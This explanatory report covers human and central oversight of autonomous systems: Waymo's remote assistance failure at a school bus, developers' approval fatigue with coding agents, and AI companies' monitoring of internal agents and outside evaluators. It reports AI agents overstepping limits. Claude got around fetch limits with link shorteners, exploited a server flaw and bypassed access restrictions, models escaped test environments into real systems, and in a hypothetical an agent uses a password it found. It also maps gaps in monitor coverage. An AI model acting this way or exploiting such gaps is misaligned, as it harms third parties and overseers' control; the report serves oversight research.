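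Just before 8 am, a school bus had stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals. The Waymo car, which had no passengers, was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. It sent an agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, so having human drivers on the spot did not guarantee safety either. Nobody was hurt.

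At Kenwood High School, the central staff were right, but their correction didn't reach the police. In Austin, the car had correctly stopped, and the hub's answer led it to drive on.

In earlier cases, the car's own software had been at fault. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo explained one cause in a recall notice that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 software release changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault and finished updating the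 software on 17 November.

The August release went to the whole fleet, so thousands of cars could make the same mistake until Waymo corrected it, whereas the agent in Michigan misdirected one car. If agents make mistakes independently of the software, they could catch some of the faults that the cars share. But an agent can help only after a car asks, and a car may not ask if its software has wrongly determined that it should clear the road.

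### Whether a car can reject bad advice

Waymo says that its software can reject advice, and McNamara's letter says that the software is designed to refuse unsafe paths. All seven companies investigated in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, gave similar assurances. The report argues that the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances.

The assurance is probably more convincing when an agent suggests a path, because the software can check the path against what the sensors detect. The car that waited for the cyclist did roughly that. If the car asks whether a bus's signals are active, it does so because the software isn't sure, so it has much less to check the answer against. Bainbridge's operators had a similar problem, since they had to supervise a computer that supposedly made better decisions than they did.

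The software could still give some weight to its own evidence. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", that chance is still about 16%. Waiting takes a few seconds and passing could kill a child, so a cautious system would stay stopped and ask again. The NTSB has not yet explained why the car in Austin accepted the answer.

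In its report, Markey's office also asks whether the agent in the Austin case held a US driving licence, and whether a slow connection had supplied outdated information. Neither explanation seems likely. The agent was in Michigan, and the licensing concern is about Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who hold local licences. The typical one-way delay to Waymo's US centres is about 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off. A misleading camera view or a hurried agent seems at least as plausible. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, which may put some pressure on them to answer quickly.

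The report has stronger evidence of secrecy, since none of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles needed help. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and said he was preparing legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

### School buses after the fix

The software update doesn't seem to have ended the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified took place after Waymo said the update was complete. Opening the inquiry does not mean NHTSA has found that the update failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that Waymo says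 it has had no citations since March.

Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped and then moved off while a pupil was crossing. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. Those cameras are a good independent check because they belong to neither the car nor the hub. Waymo's own monitoring did catch the first known case of the August fault, which led to no citation.

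The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Koopman estimates that the cars' record around school buses was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers', but calls this a rough calculation. Waymo says its cars are safer than human drivers overall, with 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse over their first 127 million driverless miles. Both could be true, because encounters with school buses are a small part of driving.

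The published evidence doesn't show how many of the later incidents began with a wrong answer from an agent. Waymo could find out, because it logs every exchange between its cars and its agents. If most of the cars never asked for help, the software needs to be better at detecting when its uncertainty is high. If most asked and an agent answered "No", the remedy would be a second opinion or a rule that the car stays put, and giving more weight to the software's own assessment might even help.

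## Developers and users who supervise their own AI agents

Someone who gives a task to an AI agent on their own computer oversees it locally. They chose the task and usually know the files it affects, so they are much closer to the work than Waymo's remote staff, who answer questions about streets they see only through a car's cameras. Most of the evidence on this local oversight comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents heavily.

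### One coding task from plan to review

Suppose a developer at the parts company wants the ordering page to warn garages when they type an extra zero in a quantity. She asks an agent to add the warning. The agent reads the code and proposes to compare each quantity with the garage's average order over the past year. She points out that a new garage has no past orders, and the agent changes the plan.

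The agent then starts work and asks permission before running a command or changing a file. She lets it run the existing tests but refuses when it asks to copy the customer database. Later she sees it rewriting the payment page, which has nothing to do with the task, and interrupts it. When it finishes, she reads the changed lines, runs the tests again and orders 40 brake drums from a test account to see whether the warning appears.

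A developer manages by permission when she approves an agent's plan and steps, and by exception when she interrupts it. Her final review can catch mistakes in the code, but it comes too late if a command has already deleted data or sent it to someone.

### What developers check and what they skip

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked for Microsoft, the researchers' employer.

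The developers put in much of their effort before their agents started work. They wrote instruction files, listed things the agents must never delete, argued with them about the plan and split the work into small pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched the agents work, and most never made a point of reading the agents' reasoning. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small and the agents finished them quickly. If so, the habit would be riskier on longer tasks.

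The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Many found the agent's code harder to understand than their own. They also felt they had to recheck everything each time the agent fixed a problem, in case it had changed something else.

To save time, they relied on four rules of thumb:

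- if the plan is good, the agent has probably followed it;
- if the code passes its tests, it is correct;
- a quick look is enough to spot a problem;
- when the subject is unfamiliar, it is reasonable to trust the agent.

These shortcuts can fail when the developer most needs a check. If an agent wrongly assumes that garages order brake drums by the box, for example, it may write tests based on the same assumption, and its code will pass them. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said every line "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers matched, but both agents can make the same mistake.

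Seventeen interviews can't show how common these habits are. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, who were not a representative sample. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Such commands may be rarer than the other problems, or developers may be worse at noticing them.

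### Approving one command at a time

Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily approve commands carefully. Among surveyed developers who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

Approval requests are hard to review carefully. Most show only a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a set-up script. A user who approves it allows whatever the script contains. The paper found that weak user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported incidents it examined. In 80 of those 105, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31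 the request had given them too little information.

People also get used to approval requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, and a third of the 107 who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users before running commands or changing files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue".

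Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic AI check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

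The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than people protecting their own projects and knew less about the code. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the fastest to click. But even if people did several times better on their own projects, they would still miss many dangerous commands.

The testers added little to the automatic check, blocking only six of the 116 commands it missed. They would have blocked about 16 if their failures had been unrelated to the check's, so they weren't fully independent of it.

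In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default on its individual and team plans, but still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that the check was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it had missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

Users appear to think harder about Claude Code's plans than about its permission requests. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans but only 3% of the requests. Most commands are probably harmless, and some users may reject a plan just to adjust it, so the gap doesn't measure how well they judge plans or requests.

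### From permission to exception

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, before the default changed. New users used automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Interruptions rose too. Users with about 10 sessions behind them interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a message and stopping.)

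This looks like a shift from management by permission to management by exception. A user who approves each step can block a bad command by refusing it, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once they turn approval off, interrupting is their main way to stop the agent during a turn. Interruptions could therefore rise even if users were no more alert than before.

Anthropic thinks the figures suggest that experienced users actively monitor the agent. But it acknowledges that these users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's settings started new users on manual approval. The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users, who may have worked differently from the start. Everyone in this comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the figures in February had averaged about five a day.

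The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The increase is four interruptions per 100 turns, and many interruptions have nothing to do with catching mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares apply to experienced users, such users give the agent context or corrections mid-turn about three times per 100 turns.

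Users seem to correct an agent much more after it stops than while it is working. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers, who pushed back in half of all turns by correcting the agent, reporting a failure or interrupting it. Users kept only 59% of the agents' code in the versions they saved to their projects.

Automatic approvals and interruptions don't show whether oversight got better or worse, because nobody counted the mistakes that users missed. Suppose two agents each make ten serious mistakes in 100 turns. One user interrupts five times and stops a mistake each time. The other interrupts nine times but stops only three mistakes, since six of the interruptions are because the agent is slow.

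Interruptions also have to come in time. They can stop an agent halfway through rewriting a page, but probably can't stop a deletion that takes a second. Researchers could compare the two styles of oversight by planting mistakes in agents' work, as with the packers' lists.

### Whether a better display helps people find errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether people find more errors when they can see an agent's work more clearly. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser and displays a long record of its steps.

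In the first study, participants worked with the agent on set tasks. They ended up with the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

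The second study tested different summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when given a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when given a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. But the tasks also differed between summaries, which could explain the gap. Several people who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

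In the third study, the researchers added the list to the ordinary display and linked each item to the evidence for it. Each participant judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. The table's counts are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right judgments overall | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
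| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display didn't help participants recognise more wrong answers. The small overall gain came from participants accepting two correct answers that they would otherwise have rejected. They recognised errors about 40 seconds faster with it, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. They were also more confident when they were wrong, which might make them less likely to check again.

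One reason may be that the display repeated the agent's own account. The researchers wrote the lists by hand, but if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the list showed a green tick. Participants could also search the web themselves, which may have narrowed the difference between the displays. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

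### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", extending Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to people who use agents. Agents take over the work that would keep people's knowledge fresh. They also produce material faster than anyone can read it and ask for approval so often that people stop thinking about their answers.

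Their evidence includes research on skill loss after using automation, studies in which people accepted wrong AI suggestions, developers' complaints that supervising agents is tedious, and the rules of thumb that Dhanorkar and colleagues recorded. Together, this evidence supports the claims that people who use AI can lose skills or fail to acquire them, as in the programmers' learning trial, and that they often check its work badly.

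The claim that overseeing agents causes a lasting decline in the ability to oversee them is an inference, because the studies described are mostly about using AI or other automation to do a task. Testing it directly would mean following agent supervisors for months and measuring whether they catch fewer mistakes than at the start. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, so it looks more like tiredness or habit than lost skill, and a break might reverse it.

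Mitchell and colleagues also infer a possible feedback loop. If companies train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Users would then check even less. This is plausible, but they don't report a measured case.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, estimates that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A developer who works this way may get enough practice at planning to stay good at it, but get worse at reading code and so become more likely to miss mistakes in the finished program.

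Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. Among other things, they suggest:

- asking users to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation;
- saving approval requests for decisions that need human judgment, and grouping related changes so that users can review them together;
- planting known errors to see whether users catch them, and arranging breaks or retraining for those who don't;
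- having people regularly do the underlying work without AI;
- no longer rewarding people for the volume of output they approve.

They haven't tested these measures as a package. They warn that monitoring users could turn into workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike designs that make them think harder. Planted errors seem the most useful place to start, because they would also show whether oversight is declining. Asking for the user's view first seems less certain to help, since the military planners who made their own list before seeing the software's showed no clear benefit.

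Mitchell and colleagues also reply to the objection that better tools will solve the problem. They agree that tools can help, but argue that explanations can mislead people and that no display can eliminate the fatigue of a long session. The display experiment partly supports them, because the improved version made people more confident in wrong answers.

Their proposal that the person who approves an agent's output should not be the person who benefits from it also conflicts with local oversight, because someone who sets an agent a task nearly always benefits when it is finished. A colleague would have less reason to approve the work without checking it properly, but would know less about it.

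### What the user knows that a central team would not

In the aquarium task, prices changed daily and were different for Washington State residents, so the right answer depended on which days the family would visit and whether they lived in the state. The three participants who noticed the changing prices each wanted a different calculation. A reviewer at a central office could read every step the agent took and still not know which answer the family needed.

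The developer at the parts company has the same advantage. She knows the warning is meant to catch typing errors, not to discourage large orders, and that a bus company's garage orders 200 oil filters every April. She also expects the warning to appear on perhaps one order in 500. If it appears on one in ten, she will know something is wrong, even though the code passes every test. A central reviewer would see only permitted commands and successful tests.

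Users seem to rely on this kind of knowledge. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67% said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. Judging whether a request fits requires knowing what the task is for, but not fully understanding the command.

Knowing the subject may also help when things go wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, Anthropic found clear evidence of eventual success in 15% of those led by experts in the subject, compared with 4% of those led by novices. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules the program had to enforce. However, an AI rated people's expertise from the transcripts of these sessions, so it may have rated some people higher because their sessions went well.

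Users can write some of this knowledge down. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that the file of instructions describing a project to the agent was "the most important asset", and a central team could read it too. But people tend to leave out what seems too obvious to mention. For example, a developer might not think to write down the bus company's April order until the new warning stopped it.

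Not every user has this knowledge, though. Someone who asks an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language knows what the program is for but may not be able to judge how it works. Users also can't tell whether a mistake their agent makes is common among their colleagues' agents, but company-wide monitoring might reveal this.

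## Central monitoring of AI agents inside AI companies

AI companies use their own agents heavily, and the leading ones now monitor that use centrally. An automated system reads what the agents did and flags anything suspicious. Staff then decide which flags matter.

### From an agent's session to a human reviewer

In March 2026, OpenAI described its system for monitoring internal coding agents. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), the system reads agents' sessions after they end and looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security rules. The monitor, OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 Thinking, examines both the agent's actions and its written reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people.

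In a hypothetical example, an engineer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent can't open a file it needs, so it uses a password it finds in another project. The test passes and the engineer moves on. The monitor later flags the session because nobody had given the agent that password. A reviewer then has to find out whether the engineer had agreed to the agent using the password, what else the agent opened, and whether other agents have done the same.

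By then the agent has already used the password. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models up to 15 July, distinguishes this kind of monitoring from measures that can block an action before it happens, such as sandboxes, which confine an agent to a closed environment, automatic filters, and reviews of code changes.

Anthropic's case for monitoring after the event depends partly on repetition. A model inclined to cause harm would probably try more than once, and many of its attempts would happen where the monitor could see them. The monitor would probably catch at least one, and staff could then stop the rest. If the monitor covers a share c of the agents' work and flags a share d of the harmful actions it reads, the chance that it flags at least one of n attempts is

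1 − (1 − c × d)ⁿ.

If c is 0.75 and d is 0.5, the monitor has a 38% chance of flagging a single attempt and a 99% chance of flagging at least one of ten. Monitoring after the event therefore suits repeated, reversible harm, while blocking matters more when one action could do permanent damage. The formula also assumes that the chance of detecting each attempt is independent of the others. If an agent makes all ten attempts through a tool that the monitor doesn't cover, the chance of flagging any of them is zero.

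### How much the monitors cover

The best public estimate of monitoring coverage comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It estimated that about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

*OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that the system reviews tens of millions of interactions. If METR's range applied to them, for every 30 million eligible interactions there would be another 2 million to 10 million that the system could not review.

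thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's August report disclosed an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. One instance doesn't show how much of the company's agent activity normally goes unmonitored.

There is less public information about what happens after a flag. Neither company seems to have published how many people review flags, how long they spend on each, or how often they wrongly dismiss one. As with the packers' lists, a company would have to plant errors to estimate how many go unnoticed.

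These figures matter because serious problems are probably rare. Suppose that one in 100,000 of 30 million interactions is seriously wrong, and that the monitor flags 80% of these and one in 1,000 of the harmless ones. Reviewers would receive about 30,000 flags, of which 240 would be real and more than 99% would be false alarms. At five minutes each, the flags would take about 2,500 hours to review. The reviewers might then start dismissing flags too quickly, just as the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved dangerous commands more often late in a session.

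### What a central team can do that a user can't

A user who sees an agent shorten a web address may think nothing of it. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it is one of four kinds of unintended behaviour. Claude, the company's model, had used link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool it uses to fetch web pages. It had also:

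- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.

Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. Some involved US government websites, and the company notified each agency and briefed the White House. Few users would have known whom to tell, or that their case was one of several.

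A central team can also search old records for a problem that nobody recognised when it happened. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by reviewing the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*).

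The review supports keeping central records, but it also shows that a company can keep records without noticing what is in them. Anthropic began this search only after another company had announced a similar problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security, since a third-party test environment had mistakenly given the models internet access, and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

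Central monitoring doesn't depend on the user paying attention, which matters more as one person takes on more agents. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The researcher could not have read everything the agents did.

A central team can also apply one standard to every engineer. One engineer might let an agent use any password it finds while another objects, but the company can forbid it for everyone. A bad rule would apply to everyone too, so the company still needs to hear from engineers when a rule stops reasonable work.

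As in the aquarium task, a central team mainly lacks the user's knowledge of what the work is for. If the engineer had agreed in a meeting that the agent could use the other project's password, the flag would be a false alarm. If the engineer had asked for a report on European customers and the agent left out Norway, the monitor might not flag the omission. A reviewer could ask the engineer about the password, but wouldn't learn about the missing country unless the monitor flagged it.

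### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) as "low", up from "very low". In October, METR staff assessed that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low.

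They agreed mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report had far too little evidence to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

Their agreement is therefore less reassuring about the future than about July. If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, it becomes less safe as it becomes more capable, unless monitoring or training improves too. Anthropic could be right that the overall risk is low even if its monitoring were poor, so the low rating is not evidence that the monitoring works.

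The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report, which left them with a lower opinion of its monitoring than the published evidence alone would have. Someone who read only the public version would therefore probably have rated the monitoring too highly.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not inspect the monitoring system themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say Anthropic's comments changed none of their conclusions.

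### Outside evaluators and what they can publish

Evaluators who work inside a company can check more than what the company reports about itself. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish.

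*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms of the researchers' access. The six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. This could bring some local knowledge into the review, since an engineer might mention an odd session that the monitor did not flag.

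OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope. A year earlier, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessments help validate safety claims and protect against blind spots.

The terms for publication have varied. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

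| Work | What the company could do | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the text | METR disclosed the condition |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic, October 2026 | Veto or redact | No redactions |
| METR on Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Anthropic's resident evaluators, announced October 2026 | Redact narrow categories set in advance, with no veto | METR may say whether it thinks a redaction is justified |
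| OpenAI's embedded assessors, announced November 2026 | Redact confidential information and ask for delays | Too early to judge |

The November assessment shows that a company can redact important evidence without blocking an assessor's conclusions. METR was free to give its overall judgment and to list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable motive, but readers still have to trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence, much of which METR acknowledged had several plausible interpretations.

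The right to redact any non-public information also seems broader than the categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier, which include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. Perhaps Anthropic and METR had agreed the terms of this assessment before the announcement. Future publications will show whether the narrower terms apply in practice.

Reviewers can still disagree publicly when material is redacted. In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, notes anything important to its conclusions that the companies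 redacted.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, by the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026), argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. SE Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would normally have to withdraw from an audit.

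The article appeared a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and the lack of a veto resolves part of its objection, but the point about authority still stands. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but those examiners have legal authority. METR can publish a warning, but it can't order Anthropic to monitor more of its agents or to stop using one.

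### Reviewing an AI's work as a job

Monitoring also depends on people who spend their days reviewing an AI's work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 people who had marked student tests to oversee an AI doing the same task. They worked in four groups of three, from psychology and computer science. Each person had 20 minutes to check the marks on 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

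Most participants began by re-marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found this inefficient and frustrating. Some felt useless, bored or tired, although the task lasted only 20 minutes. Others worried about who was responsible for a wrong mark. One participant had a better experience looking for students the AI might have failed unfairly, which gave the work a clear purpose.

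The groups then designed screens. Two groups left out the button for accepting each mark, because it would have drawn reviewers back into marking everything. One separated finding errors from fixing them. Several participants wanted the AI to show how confident it was so that they could begin with the doubtful cases. That would help only if the AI were less confident when it was wrong. It might also lead reviewers to check less, as the NASA pilots did when the program showed them an estimate.

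Faas and colleagues connect these ideas to SMART, a model from organisational psychology in which good work is stimulating, lets people master it, gives them some autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. They derive twelve points for designers to consider, such as varying the cases, showing reviewers what their corrections achieved, and letting them choose the order of their work.

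The study is about how people experienced the task, and it doesn't show that better-designed jobs lead people to catch more errors. Marking tests also differs from investigating agents, and a reviewer at an AI company starts with flagged cases instead of the full set. But much of the advice would take little effort to try. One group wanted a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers, mainly for fun. A similar board for strange agent sessions might make the job less lonely and help reviewers notice when three of them have seen the same trick in one week.

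Reviewers could also spend part of each week using agents for ordinary coding, which would vary their work and keep their technical knowledge current. Each reviewer would then check fewer flags, so a company would need more reviewers.

### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these conditions legal duties. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

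These duties don't apply yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that the EU has delayed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education and the administration of justice, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but they aren't necessarily high-risk. That category depends largely on what a system is for, so an agent that writes code inside an AI company probably wouldn't be high-risk, however capable it was. The listed high-risk uses do include AI that monitors and evaluates workers. A company that used its agent monitor to judge employees' performance might bring the monitor under the high-risk rules, even if those rules didn't cover the agents.

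Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems that are meant to work largely without people. An overseer with the authority to stop an agent may act too late, as may a user who interrupts one.

Faas and colleagues cite Sterz et al., who say an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own actions and the motivation to do the job well. The Act deals most directly with power and knowledge. A company could train its reviewers and let them stop any agent, but still give them so many false alarms that they stop reading carefully.

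### Whether employees still report odd behaviour

There seems to be no published evidence on whether employees report strange agent behaviour less often once a central monitor exists. They might report less because they assume the monitor has already detected it, or because they worry that a report will draw attention to their own careless instructions. But a monitoring team also gives them someone to tell, and news of past incidents might make them more alert.

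Counting reports before and after a company introduces a monitor wouldn't settle this, because reports could also fall if the monitor caught the problems first or the agents improved.

A company could test whether central monitoring makes employees less likely to report problems by planting harmless but odd actions in agents' sessions, such as opening a folder unrelated to the task. It would tell employees that such exercises take place, but not when. Half of the sessions, chosen at random, would display a notice that the central team was monitoring them, and the company would compare how often employees reported the odd action in each half. With about 290 sessions in each half, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in reporting from 30% to 20%. A notice in one session can't reproduce the effect of years of monitoring, so the company would need to repeat the exercise as employees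 got used to the monitoring.

How the team responds to reports probably matters as well. UPS's specialists answered staff who questioned a route, while the airline dispatchers of the 1990s got little feedback. An engineer who reports that an agent used someone else's password and hears nothing back may not report the next case. Telling them that 14 other agents had done the same would give them a reason to keep looking. The team could also tell engineers when the monitor flags something they missed, which would give them practice at recognising it.

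## How many independent checks remain: a worked model

A central monitor gives a company a second chance to catch mistakes that people miss when checking their own agents. How much it helps depends on whether those people stay as alert as before and whether the monitor misses the same mistakes they do. Simple arithmetic shows how much each factor can matter.

This example returns to the parts depot and uses invented numbers. A packer reads the original orders and catches 60% of the wrong ones. A colleague reads them separately and catches 70%. If they miss orders for unrelated reasons, 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the wrong orders get through. The company then replaces the colleague with a central hub that catches 85%. The table shows what happens to 100 wrong orders under each arrangement.

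| | Both catch | Only colleague or hub catches | Only packer catches | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packer and colleague | 42 | 28 | 18 | 12 |
| Packer and hub, packer as alert as before | 51 | 34 | 9 | 6 |
| Packer and hub, packer defers and catches only 20% | 17 | 68 | 3 | 12 |
| Packer and hub, packer sees only what the hub shows | 60 | 25 | 0 | 15 |

If the packer stays alert, the hub halves the number of wrong orders that get through. If the packer starts to defer to the hub, 12 get through, and the company gains nothing from the better second check. In the last row, the packer still notices 60 wrong orders, but all 60 are among the 85 that the hub catches, so the other 15 get through.

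Testing the packer and the hub separately would not reveal this problem. The packer in the last row scores the same as before and the hub scores better than the colleague did, yet more wrong orders leave the building. The number to watch is r, the share of the hub's misses that the packer catches. The share of wrong orders that get through is

0.15 × (1 − r),

so this hub beats the colleague only if r is above 20%.

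An upgrade can mislead the company in the same way. Suppose a new version of the hub catches 90%, but an alert packer was already catching the five extra orders it now catches. Six orders still get through, and more will if the packer relaxes because the hub has improved.

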